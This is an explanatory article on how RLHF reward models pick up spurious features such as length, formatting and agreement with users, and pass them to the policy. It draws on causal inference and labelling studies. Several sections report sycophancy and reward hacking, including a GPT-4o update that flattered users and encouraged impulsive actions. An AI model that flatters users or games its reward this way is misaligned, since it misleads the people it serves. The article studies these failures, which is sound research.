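# How reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback pass spurious correlations to the policy

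## The reward model's place between human judgement and the policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model, called the policy, then trains to get high scores from the reward model. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that picks an action. Here it is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

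The method suits goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses as its primary reference a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, in which people compared clips of agents playing Atari games. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe for language models in 2022, and OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT the same way, with slight differences in data collection.

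A reward model is trained on a limited set of human comparisons to stand in for human judgement, and it can learn the wrong thing from them. Long answers may win more often than short ones because they tend to be more complete. A reward model fitted to that data may reward length itself, and a policy trained on that reward may learn to pad its answers. Length is then a spurious feature, because it correlates with preference in the data but is not itself a reason to reward a response. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists other examples, including agreement with a user's false claims (sycophancy) and discrimination against demographic groups.

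### From comparisons to a trained policy

Developers start with a pretrained network, which has learned to do little besides continue text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with more questions about capitals instead of answering. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example prompts with good answers until it replies as an assistant would. The standard recipe uses about 10,000 examples. The result is the base policy, which is the policy before any reinforcement learning.

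The developers then sample two or more responses to each prompt, usually from the base policy or a closely related model, and a labeller picks the better one. A preference label records that choice but little else. In early work at Anthropic, labellers marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that the developers reduced each mark to a binary choice before fitting the reward model. The preferred response may also be incorrect, since labellers sometimes have to choose between wrong answers.

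InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Pairs from one prompt overlap heavily, so OpenAI averaged over them to keep prompts with many responses from dominating the fit.

To get from comparisons to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and that only the difference between two rewards matters:

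P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the first response's reward minus the second's. When the rewards are equal, the first has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. That chance rises to about 73 per cent when its reward is higher by 1, and about 88 per cent when it is higher by 2. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change these probabilities, so a score of 3 means little without the scores of other responses to that prompt.

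People faced with complex choices may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because the three score differences must add up to zero and so cannot all be positive.

The reward model itself is usually a copy of the supervised fine-tuned network with its last layer replaced, so that it puts out one number where it used to predict the next word. For each labelled pair, with y⁺ the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one, training lowers the loss

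loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss is 0.13 if the network scores the chosen response 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower. Minimising the average loss over all pairs makes the observed choices as probable as possible. The formula doesn't include the labeller's reason for choosing, so any feature that helps predict the chosen response lowers the loss, whether it is accuracy or a cheerful opening line.

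In the last step the policy writes responses to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards the responses that scored well. The objective is expected reward minus a charge for moving away from the base policy:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the base policy, and the expectation is over prompts and responses sampled from π. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y given x) / π₀(y given x)) over those responses. A response that the policy produces ten times as often as the base policy has a log-ratio of about 2.3, so with β at 0.1 it needs roughly 0.23 points of extra reward to offset the penalty. A smaller β reduces the penalty and allows stronger optimisation of the reward.

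The standard set-up treats each response as a single action with a single reward. A long, accurate, well-formatted answer gets one number, which applies to all of its properties together.

Developers now combine learned rewards of this kind with other types. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes RLHF from two related methods. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks a mathematical answer or a piece of code. In reinforcement learning with rubrics, a language model grades a response against a list of written criteria. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the model of that name, describes a system that combines fixed rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models (language models that produce the evaluation), and rates the generative kind as harder to exploit but noisier. DeepSeek-V4 also uses a generative reward model for tasks that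 are hard to verify, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), which adds that developers often document these practices only in part. Outsiders therefore cannot say how much of a leading model's behaviour comes from a Bradley-Terry reward model.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced their rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* because preference-based rewards are opaque and "prone to spurious correlations". People can inspect a rubric's written criteria, which reduces the risk of rewarding the wrong feature. Some risk remains because the grader is another language model with its own biases. Lambert reprints a well-known judging prompt that includes an instruction not to let length influence the verdict, and cites work showing that such judges favour their own writing.

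### Arrows, common causes and mediators

A causal graph can help describe how a wrong feature reaches the policy. An arrow from A to B means that changing A, while holding B's other direct causes fixed, would change B or its probability. The graph has an arrow from prompt to response because changing the prompt changes what the base policy writes.

Observing that a response has a feature is different from giving it that feature. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, a position paper (Fokoué, 2026), uses the standard notation for this distinction: P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X is observed to be x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when X is set to x. Suppose responses with bullet points win 60 per cent of their comparisons in a preference dataset. That is an observation. An intervention would take a set of responses, add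 or remove bullet points without changing the wording, and show the results to labellers. The win rate for bullet points could then be 50 per cent, if the base policy happens to use them mostly on subjects it handles well. More observational data does not close this gap by itself, because getting from observation to intervention requires assumptions about what causes what.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate without either causing the other. Prompt difficulty can be a confounder. Hard questions may lead to both longer responses and more mistakes, so length and error correlate in the data even though shortening a response would not correct its mistakes.

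A mediator lies on the path from a cause to its effect. The base policy influences the label through the responses it writes, so the responses are a mediator. If a different base policy produced the same two responses, a labeller who reads only the text could not tell the difference.

Correlations alone cannot distinguish a mediator from a common cause, because in both cases the correlation between the outer two variables disappears when the middle one is held fixed. The two structures differ under intervention. Setting one outer variable can change the other through a mediator, but not if only a common cause connects them.

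### The pipeline as a graph

Researchers have mostly drawn parts of the RLHF graph. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, cover the stretch from the prompt and two responses, through the unobserved rewards in a labeller's head, to the label. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) covers a later stretch, from the features of a prompt and response to the score that the reward model predicts. Joined up and extended to the policy, the graph looks like this:

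- prompt, base policy → responses
- prompt, responses, labeller → label
- labels (with the texts they belong to), pretrained network → reward model
- reward model, base policy, training prompts, algorithm → trained policy

In the standard pipeline, the labels affect the trained policy only through the reward model. Once the reward model is frozen, changing every label would have no effect on reinforcement learning.

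A policy can also learn a spurious correlation without the reward model. In an experiment on sycophancy, Wang and colleagues built a dataset in which 80 per cent of chosen responses and 20 per cent of rejected ones began with "Yes, you are right." They also used this dataset for supervised fine-tuning before any reinforcement learning, so the policy could have picked up the phrase from the fine-tuning text alone. Researchers have to check for this possibility before they attribute a habit to the reward model.

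On the main route from human judgement to the policy, the labeller's reasons are lost early. Say a labeller prefers an answer because it gets a date right, and the answer also happens to be longer and more confident in tone. The label records only that this answer won, so it would be identical if the labeller had chosen the answer for its tone. The reward model has to infer the labellers' criteria from many such records, and it outputs a single score. *Lecture 8*, from the lectures that accompany Lambert's book, lists helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness among the qualities that this score has to compress. The date and the labeller's interest in it can affect the policy only through their contribution to the score.

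Two further features of the graph complicate any causal claim about a finished model. First, the reward model and the policy usually start from the same fine-tuned network, so that network is a common cause of both. A bias towards lists from pretraining could appear in the reward model's scores and in the policy's answers without having passed from one to the other. Second, developers often collect new labels on the latest policy's responses and train again, as Meta did over several rounds for Llama 2, so a habit from one round can appear in the responses that labellers judge in the next. An accurate graph therefore needs a separate copy of each variable for every round.

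### Three problems that share a name

Writers on reward models use the word "confounding" loosely, and the looseness matters because the cures differ.

Confounding, in the strict sense, occurs when the same factor influences both which prompts a person labels and which responses that person prefers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, who believe they are the first to treat this case explicitly in preference learning, give the example of medical experts who write their own prompts and then judge the answers. Their expertise leads them to ask about niche topics, which draw answers full of jargon, and also to like such answers more than other people do.

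Some invented numbers show how far it can mislead. Let experts be 20 per cent of all labellers but the authors of 80 per cent of niche prompts, and let them prefer the jargon-heavy answer 90 per cent of the time, against 30 per cent for everybody else. Among the niche prompts in the dataset, jargon then wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78 per cent of comparisons. Hand the same prompts to labellers at random and it wins 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42 per cent. The second calculation is the usual correction for a common cause C:

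P(label | do(text)) = Σ P(label | text, C = c) · P(C = c), summed over the values c

Adjusting for differences between expert and lay labellers works only if somebody recorded who the labellers were and both groups labelled the same kinds of prompts (the condition of overlap). Assigning prompts to labellers at random removes the confounding. Experts and laypeople will still have different tastes, and an average over the two may suit neither, but their disagreement is no longer a confounder. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the responses. The worry is that this encourages sycophancy, but the roles are hard to separate in a conversation of several turns, because the writer has to pick an answer in real time for the exchange to continue.

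People much more often say "confounding" when they mean that the reward model bases its score on a correlate of quality. Fokoué calls this "surface-feature confounding", which fits poorly with the paper's own definition of a confounder as a cause of both variables. In the paper's diagram, one arrow runs from the response to its surface features, such as length, formatting or a confident tone, and another runs from those features to the estimated reward, so the features are mediators. The problem is that lengthening the response really does raise its score. A common cause may well explain why length and quality became correlated in the training data, but the fault is now in the reward model, and editing a feature and checking whether the score changes will reveal it.

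Calling such a feature spurious is also partly a value judgement. Wang and colleagues' graph includes an arrow from the spurious factor directly to the label, to represent biased labellers. If labellers do choose longer answers because they are longer, then length causes the label, and a reward model that scores longer answers higher contains no statistical error about their choices. It is wrong only by an outside standard. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they write that "true" causality "represents the user's belief about what is true". This is a particular problem for RLHF because much of what preference training changes is style. There is no sharp line between a clearer layout and a merely showier one, and collecting more labels of the same kind will not provide one.

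The word could also be used more loosely for a problem in interpreting the finished policy. Suppose that after training, the policy's answers are longer, have more headings and sound more confident. These traits may already have occurred together in the base policy's responses. If so, rewarding only headings or only length would have increased both. Someone comparing the policy before and after training would see all three traits increase and could not tell which one training had selected for.

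Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the same difficulty in preference data. If work-related prompts always draw formal answers, nobody can separate the effect of topic from the effect of tone, and if they nearly always do, separating them takes a great deal of data. Statisticians would call this a failure of identification, because several causal explanations fit the same evidence. Recording who the labellers were does not help. Adding and removing headings in an otherwise fixed response is an easy way to test whether the reward model favours them, but the policy may have changed because of some other trait that earns more reward. Finding out requires changing how the reward model scores headings, training the policy again and checking whether it still produces them.

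## What causes a preference label

During reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses that no labeller has seen, and the reward model has to score them. The labels must therefore support a causal prediction of which response people would choose if they saw a new pair. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's setup, the prompt and its two responses are the treatment and the label is the outcome, as in a drug trial.

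### Three assumptions

A potential outcome, written L(x; y, y′), is the label a person would give on seeing prompt x with responses y and y′. It is 1 if the person would prefer y and 0 if not. Each person has a potential outcome for every possible prompt and pair of responses, but a dataset contains only those for the texts each labeller saw. Drug trials have the same problem, since nobody can both take a drug and go without it. But a trial compares only a few treatments, while almost every row of preference data is a different treatment.

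Three assumptions make it possible to predict the missing labels:

- Consistency: the label in the dataset is the labeller's potential outcome for the texts they saw, so L = L(X; Y, Y′).
- Unconfoundedness: potential outcomes are independent of which texts a labeller saw. People who judge answers about tax law must not have systematically different tastes from people who judge poems.
- Overlap: every prompt and pair of interest has some chance of occurring, so 0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′) < 1.

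The proof takes two steps, with E standing for an average over labellers:

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L(x; y, y′) given X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′] = E[L given X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′]

The first expression is the average label that everybody would give this pair. Overlap guarantees that some people see the pair, and unconfoundedness means that their average label would be the same as everybody else's. Consistency then lets us use the labels they actually gave, so the last expression is an ordinary win rate.

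Win rates determine only the difference between the rewards for two responses to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the win rates unchanged. A developer therefore cannot conclude that the policy handles cooking better than law because its average score is higher on cooking prompts than on legal ones.

Overlap between exact texts is unattainable because most responses occur only once, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use a weaker condition. They assume that a text affects the reward only through a limited number of features, such as topic, accuracy and length, and require every combination of those features to occur. A new response then only needs to resemble earlier ones in the features that matter. These should include features of the prompt, since people may want a summary to be more concise than a story.

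The reward model is not given this list, so it has to learn the features from the data. Ordinary preference data can violate all three assumptions. They are sufficient but not necessary, and weaker ones may be enough when the data come from several different settings.

### Labels without a stable preference behind them

Consistency fails if the same person could label the same texts differently for reasons that the dataset omits. For example, labellers may systematically favour the response on the left of the screen. If developers record the order of the responses, they can include it in the treatment. Randomising the order keeps this habit from favouring any particular kind of response.

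*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues from sixty years of survey research that some labels reflect no preference. In a 1964 study, people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. At other times, people form a real preference on the spot that depends on how they are asked. They may choose A over B in a direct comparison but rate B higher on a scale.

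Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such inconsistency in two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, and found that it skewed the ratings in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

Inconsistency alone does little damage. Someone who picks A over B three times out of four has a weak preference, which the Bradley-Terry model represents as a reward difference of 1.1. Inconsistency is more harmful when answers vary with the wording of the question or the order of the options, because a reward model can learn that pattern as if it were a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one, so the 18.6 per cent figure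 should not be applied to, say, coding help.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that labels also shift with the labeller's state during a session. If long conversations tend to come up late in a shift, when labellers are tired, time into the shift would be a confounder because it affects both what labellers see and how they judge it.

### Labellers who write their own prompts

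Unconfoundedness concerns who labels which texts. It fails for the medical experts described earlier, whose expertise shapes both their questions and their tastes.

As in that example, people often judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' data practices, quotes Meta's instruction that Llama 2 annotators "first write a prompt", and notes that Anthropic collected prompts similarly in 2022. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, also vote on answers to their own questions.

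Correcting for the labeller's goal or expertise, C, means estimating E[L(x; y, y′) | C = c] separately for each type of labeller. This works only if each type has some chance of judging every kind of prompt and response pair (overlap), which is seldom true when people write their own prompts.

Anthropic's public dataset HH-RLHF is an extreme case. Half of its comparisons record which response was more helpful, and the prompts are mostly requests for assistance. The other half record which response was more harmless, in reply to prompts that labellers wrote to provoke bad behaviour. In the original data, no labeller judged responses to ordinary requests for harm.

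### One score for people who disagree

Randomly assigning prompts would remove this confounding, but the labellers would still differ. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. This includes the labeller's identity and goal, and even the day of the week if it affects their judgement.

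Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on paying for college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users each lose 1 unit of usefulness when an answer mentions the grant, and the other 20 per cent each gain 10. Mentioning it raises average usefulness by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But an answer that mentions the grant wins only 20 per cent of comparisons with one that omits it, so a Bradley-Terry reward model scores it about 1.4 points lower.

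Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, a fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average win rate against the alternatives. With more than two responses, this ranking can differ from majority opinion.

Suppose 60 per cent of labellers rank three responses A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with B and 60 per cent with C, for an average of 60 per cent. B wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, for an average of 70 per cent. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although most labellers prefer A. If the developers had left C out of the dataset, A would have ranked first.

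Labellers who understand this have a reason to lie. If the majority in the example falsely rank B last, B's average drops to 40 per cent and A ranks first.

No algorithm can always recover average usefulness from comparisons. A comparison shows which response a person prefers but not by how much, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that different averages can produce identical comparison data. When hidden context acts like random noise that is the same for every response, ranking responses by comparisons usually gives the same order as ranking them by average usefulness. The Pell Grant case is different because the people who disagree with the majority have much more at stake.

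The effect appears in real data from HH-RLHF. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on the helpfulness half, one on the harmlessness half and one on both. They tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above a safe one on 52.4 per cent of these prompts, the harmlessness model on 3.7 per cent and the combined model on 25.1 per cent. But the harmlessness model did no better than chance at identifying the more helpful response, succeeding 49.5 per cent of the time.

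One remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range suggests that people judged similar responses by different standards. In one version, the text explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77 per cent on the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent on the two combined. In another version, ranking responses by the low end of the range cut the jailbreak figure from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The method detects disagreement between labellers, but people still have to work out its source.

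### The HH-RLHF experiment

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the same dataset to measure what happens when a labeller's objective is correlated with the type of prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels, so every pair in the helpfulness half also had a harmlessness label, and vice versa. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could therefore vary ρ, the probability that a prompt's type matches the labeller's objective. At ρ = 1.0 the two always match, as in the original data, and at ρ = 0.5 they are unrelated. They built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, each split equally between the two objectives.

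Three kinds of reward model were trained on each set. Each takes as input the labeller's objective and a numerical summary of the text, computed by the language model Llama-3-8B.

- The base model feeds the summary and the objective into a single network.
- The multihead model first turns the text into a shared representation, then passes it to one of two output networks, depending on the objective.
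- The adversarial model adds a network that tries to guess the objective from the shared representation. Training pushes the representation to defeat the guesser, which should remove clues about the type of prompt while keeping the features that affect people's choices.

The relevant test uses inconsistent examples, where the prompt is of one type and the labeller has the other objective. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

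| ρ in training | Base, inconsistent | Multihead, inconsistent | Adversarial, inconsistent | Adversarial, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| 0.6 | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 67.3% |
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |

At ρ = 1.0, all three models scored just below 55 per cent on inconsistent examples, and the adversarial model did worst. No architecture could make up for the lack of inconsistent examples in training. At ρ = 0.8, with only about 6,000 inconsistent comparisons in training, the adversarial model achieved three quarters of the improvement that full randomisation brought and lost only half a point on consistent examples.

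Adversarial training helped most when the correlation was strong but imperfect. It beat the multihead model by 2.6 points at ρ = 0.9 and 2.7 at ρ = 0.8. It was still 0.8 points ahead at ρ = 0.5, where objective and prompt type are uncorrelated in the training data, so part of its advantage may come from something other than removing the correlation.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar present this as a study of confounding. But their reward models are given each labeller's objective and can adjust for it, so changing ρ mainly changes overlap. The researchers acknowledge that real datasets seldom record objectives, which makes the practical problem harder than the experiment. The labels for inconsistent examples are also synthetic, so accuracy on those examples does not directly measure agreement with people.

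Overlap can also fail on the response side, because labellers choose only among the responses that models write. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their choices with the output of 21 language models. People varied widely in whether they preferred responses that reflect traditional or secular values, but the models nearly always wrote secular ones. A set of four sampled responses included a traditional one only 15 per cent of the time, and raising the sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not reliably increase that rate.

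Collecting more labels on such responses would add little information about who prefers the traditional kind. Zhang and colleagues instead prompted a single model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", and the figure rose to 60 per cent. Training methods learned these preferences better from these responses than from responses sampled separately from 21 models.

### Whether labellers like agreement or correctness

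Labellers may prefer a response that agrees with the user for two reasons. Users are often right, so responses that agree with them are often correct, and a labeller who cares only about correctness will choose them. Labellers may also like agreement for its own sake. If they care only about correctness, adding enough prompts in which the user is wrong would train the reward model not to reward agreement itself, but if they like agreement, those prompts would produce more labels that favour it.

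Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tried to separate the two statistically. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted the human choice for 71.3 per cent of new pairs, about the same accuracy as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 per cent. With the other features held fixed, agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive, though truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

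That suggests a preference for agreement, but the regression controls only for the qualities GPT-4 rated. If agreeing answers are also better in some way that GPT-4 missed, the estimated effect of agreement includes the effect of that difference.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, sorting the examples by whether the user's claim was valid. In three datasets, an automated grader rated how much each response agreed with the user. The third dataset, Community Alignment, is the one Zhang and colleagues collected with their more varied responses. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

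| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Much of the apparent preference for agreement comes from cases where the user was right. In HH-RLHF, the preference nearly disappears when the user makes an invalid moral claim, but in Chatbot Arena it is strongest for such claims, so correctness cannot explain it there. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback does not consistently favour flattery, and that the result depends on who the labellers are and what instructions they receive. They add that a reward model trained on a dataset full of valid claims can still learn to favour agreement in general, even if the labellers chose agreeing answers for good reasons.

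Labellers can also choose a false answer while trying to find the true one. Sharma and colleagues showed crowd-workers 266 misconceptions, each with one response that corrected the user and one that agreed persuasively. The workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder to spot. Their mistaken choices would reward agreement even if none of them cared about pleasing the user.

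### When the author of the prompt is the judge

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest another reason why labellers favour agreement: they may share the user's mistake and prefer the response that matches their own belief. This should happen most when the user and the labeller are the same person. They therefore conjecture that reward models and policies become more sycophantic when the prompt's own author provides the labels than when somebody else does.

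They did not test the conjecture, and the existing data do not settle it. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is consistent with the conjecture, since people there vote on answers to their own prompts. But Arena also differs from the other datasets in its users, models and instructions. The results on misconceptions suggest that using separate labellers would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Separate labellers would probably help least with popular mistakes, because a randomly chosen labeller is likely to share the prompt writer's belief.

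In a fairly simple test, the person who wrote each prompt and a randomly chosen stranger would label the same pair of responses, one agreeing with a false belief in the prompt and one correcting it. A suitable measure, from Shapira and colleagues, is the average log-odds that the agreeing response is preferred. Their theorems connect this measure to the trained policy's behaviour.

OpenAI used ratings from the people who wrote the prompts in the reward for an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the same week, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A fuller account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025),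 reported that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the update's changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Such ratings come from people judging answers to their own questions, often about their own lives. Before release, OpenAI also tested the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. That test had much the same weakness as the new reward signal, because both counted users' approval as success. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks included no test for sycophancy, and it released the update.

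It is unclear how much the thumbs data contributed, because neither of OpenAI's accounts describes a training run in which only the feedback signal changed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. Memory is a plausible alternative cause, because it can increase agreement without any change to the reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

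### Collecting labels differently

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard random assignment of prompts and responses to a representative group of people as the gold standard. The drawback is that many labellers then judge answers to questions they would never ask. A layperson judging an answer about cardiology may have little besides its tone to judge by, and only the person who wrote the question knows what it was for.

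Partial randomisation may be a reasonable compromise. If two types of prompt are equally common, randomly assigning 40 per cent of prompts would send about 20 per cent of all prompts to labellers with the other goal. That matches ρ = 0.8, where the adversarial model had made most of its gains.

If people other than the prompt's author label the responses, the author's beliefs no longer influence the label. Having several people label the same responses also shows how much they disagree. In Community Alignment, at least ten annotators labelled the responses to each of 2,582 prompts. The same effort could have covered ten times as many prompts with one label each. Separate labellers need time and reference material, or they will miss persuasive errors as Sharma and colleagues' crowd-workers did.

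Developers can also ask labellers for reasons. A note that an answer won because it got a date right adds information missing from the label, and the Community Alignment dataset includes written explanations for 44 per cent of its annotations. These explanations take time to write and may be unreliable, since people who form a preference on the spot can also make up the reason for it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest requesting reasons mainly where the reward model's uncertainty about a text's features is highest.

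The most informative labels would come from pairs that differ in only one feature, such as the same answer with and without bullet points. Creating these pairs requires a language model that can change one feature without changing the others, and researchers have to decide in advance which features to test. Some features cannot be varied separately. For example, when a user says something false, a response that endorses the claim is also less accurate than one that corrects it. Researchers could instead show labellers the same two responses with and without the user's stated belief in the prompt, then check whether their choice changes.

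## How a reward model comes to reward the wrong feature

Even if labellers care only about whether a response is correct, a reward model fitted to their labels can learn to reward length. In an example with invented numbers, each pair contains one correct and one incorrect response. Labellers prefer the correct response with log-odds of 2, or 88 per cent of the time, regardless of which is longer. The correct response is longer in 80 per cent of pairs. Prompts go to labellers at random, so there is no confounding.

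Now fit a reward model that can measure length but cannot judge correctness. The longer response wins if it is correct and the labeller chooses well, or if it is incorrect and the labeller makes a mistake:

P(longer response wins) = 0.8 × 0.8808 + 0.2 × 0.1192 = 0.72848

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward equals the log-odds that the longer response wins, which are log(0.72848 / 0.27152), or about 0.99. The reward model therefore scores the longer response about 0.99 points higher, although no labeller cares about length. Collecting more labels would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the gap.

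A reward model that can also judge correctness avoids the mistake. Let a be its reward for being correct and b its reward for being longer. The correct response's reward is higher by a + b when it is the longer one and by a − b when it is the shorter one. Labellers choose the correct response with log-odds of 2 in both cases, so a + b = 2 and a − b = 2, which gives a = 2 and b = 0. The model learns that length makes no difference from the pairs in which the correct response is shorter.

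In general, a reward model gives no reward to a feature that merely correlates with the true cause of people's preferences if the dataset meets three conditions, each of which can fail. The dataset has to be large enough, contain enough pairs in which the feature and the true cause do not occur together (overlap), and follow the Bradley-Terry model in features that the reward model can detect.

### Causes that are hard to detect

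Most reward models can judge correctness to some extent. Suppose one identifies the correct response in a certain share of pairs, and its mistakes are unrelated to length. With the same labellers and unlimited data, the fitted rewards are as follows.

| Correct response identified | Reward for seeming correct | Reward for length |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0 | 0.99 |
| 75% | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 1.21 | 0.61 |
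| 99% | 1.86 | 0.12 |
| 100% | 2 | 0 |

A reward model gives some reward for length because length still helps predict which response is correct. Even a reward model that judges correctness accurately nine times out of ten rewards length more than half as much as one that cannot judge correctness at all. The problem should be worst on difficult questions, where errors are hard to spot but length and tone are just as easy to measure.

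### Features that almost always occur together

If the correct response is longer in every pair, the labels establish only that the points for correctness and the points for length add up to 2. A reward model could give 2 points for correctness, 2 for length, or 1 for each and fit the labels equally well, and no amount of similar data would distinguish between these options.

Near-perfect correlation causes a milder version of the problem. If the correct response is longer in 99 per cent of 1,000 pairs, only about ten pairs can separate the two features. The standard error of the length reward (the typical size of its chance error) is then roughly 0.5. With the original 80 per cent, 200 pairs separate them and the standard error is about 0.12. More data does help here, since 100,000 pairs would reduce the standard error to 0.05 even at 99 per cent.

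### Labels that depend on the feature itself

Labellers may also prefer longer responses. If being longer adds 0.5 to the log-odds that they choose a response, the equations become a + b = 2.5 and a − b = 1.5, so b = 0.5. The reward model then represents the labellers' preferences correctly, and its reward for length is wrong only by a standard other than those preferences.

A high win rate for long responses doesn't show which of these cases applies. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects studies that found longer responses are chosen disproportionately often in preference datasets. But in the example above, longer responses win 72.8 per cent of comparisons even when labellers are indifferent to length.

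Researchers sometimes create a spurious correlation by adding a feature to responses after they have been labelled. Wang and colleagues did this by making 80 per cent of chosen responses and 20 per cent of rejected ones open with "Yes, you are right." *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that if the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are statistically independent, a Bradley-Terry model scores a response as the log of the ratio of its frequency among chosen responses to its frequency among rejected ones. The opening phrase then adds log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39 points, to the score and its absence subtracts the same amount, a difference of 2.8 points.

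A reward model that judged quality perfectly would still reward the phrase, because the phrase helps identify the winner even when the quality of both responses is known. The data look exactly as if labellers liked the phrase. Experiments of this kind therefore test how a reward model handles a direct cue to the label, which is easier to learn than a feature that only correlates with the label's true cause.

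### Labels that do not fit the Bradley-Terry model

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) proved in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that training on preferences "generically" gives spurious features some weight, even with unlimited data and labellers who ignore those features. This seems to contradict the b = 0 calculation. Their proof concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on labelled pairs without a separate reward model but uses the same logistic loss. It assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of features and that reward differences are small.

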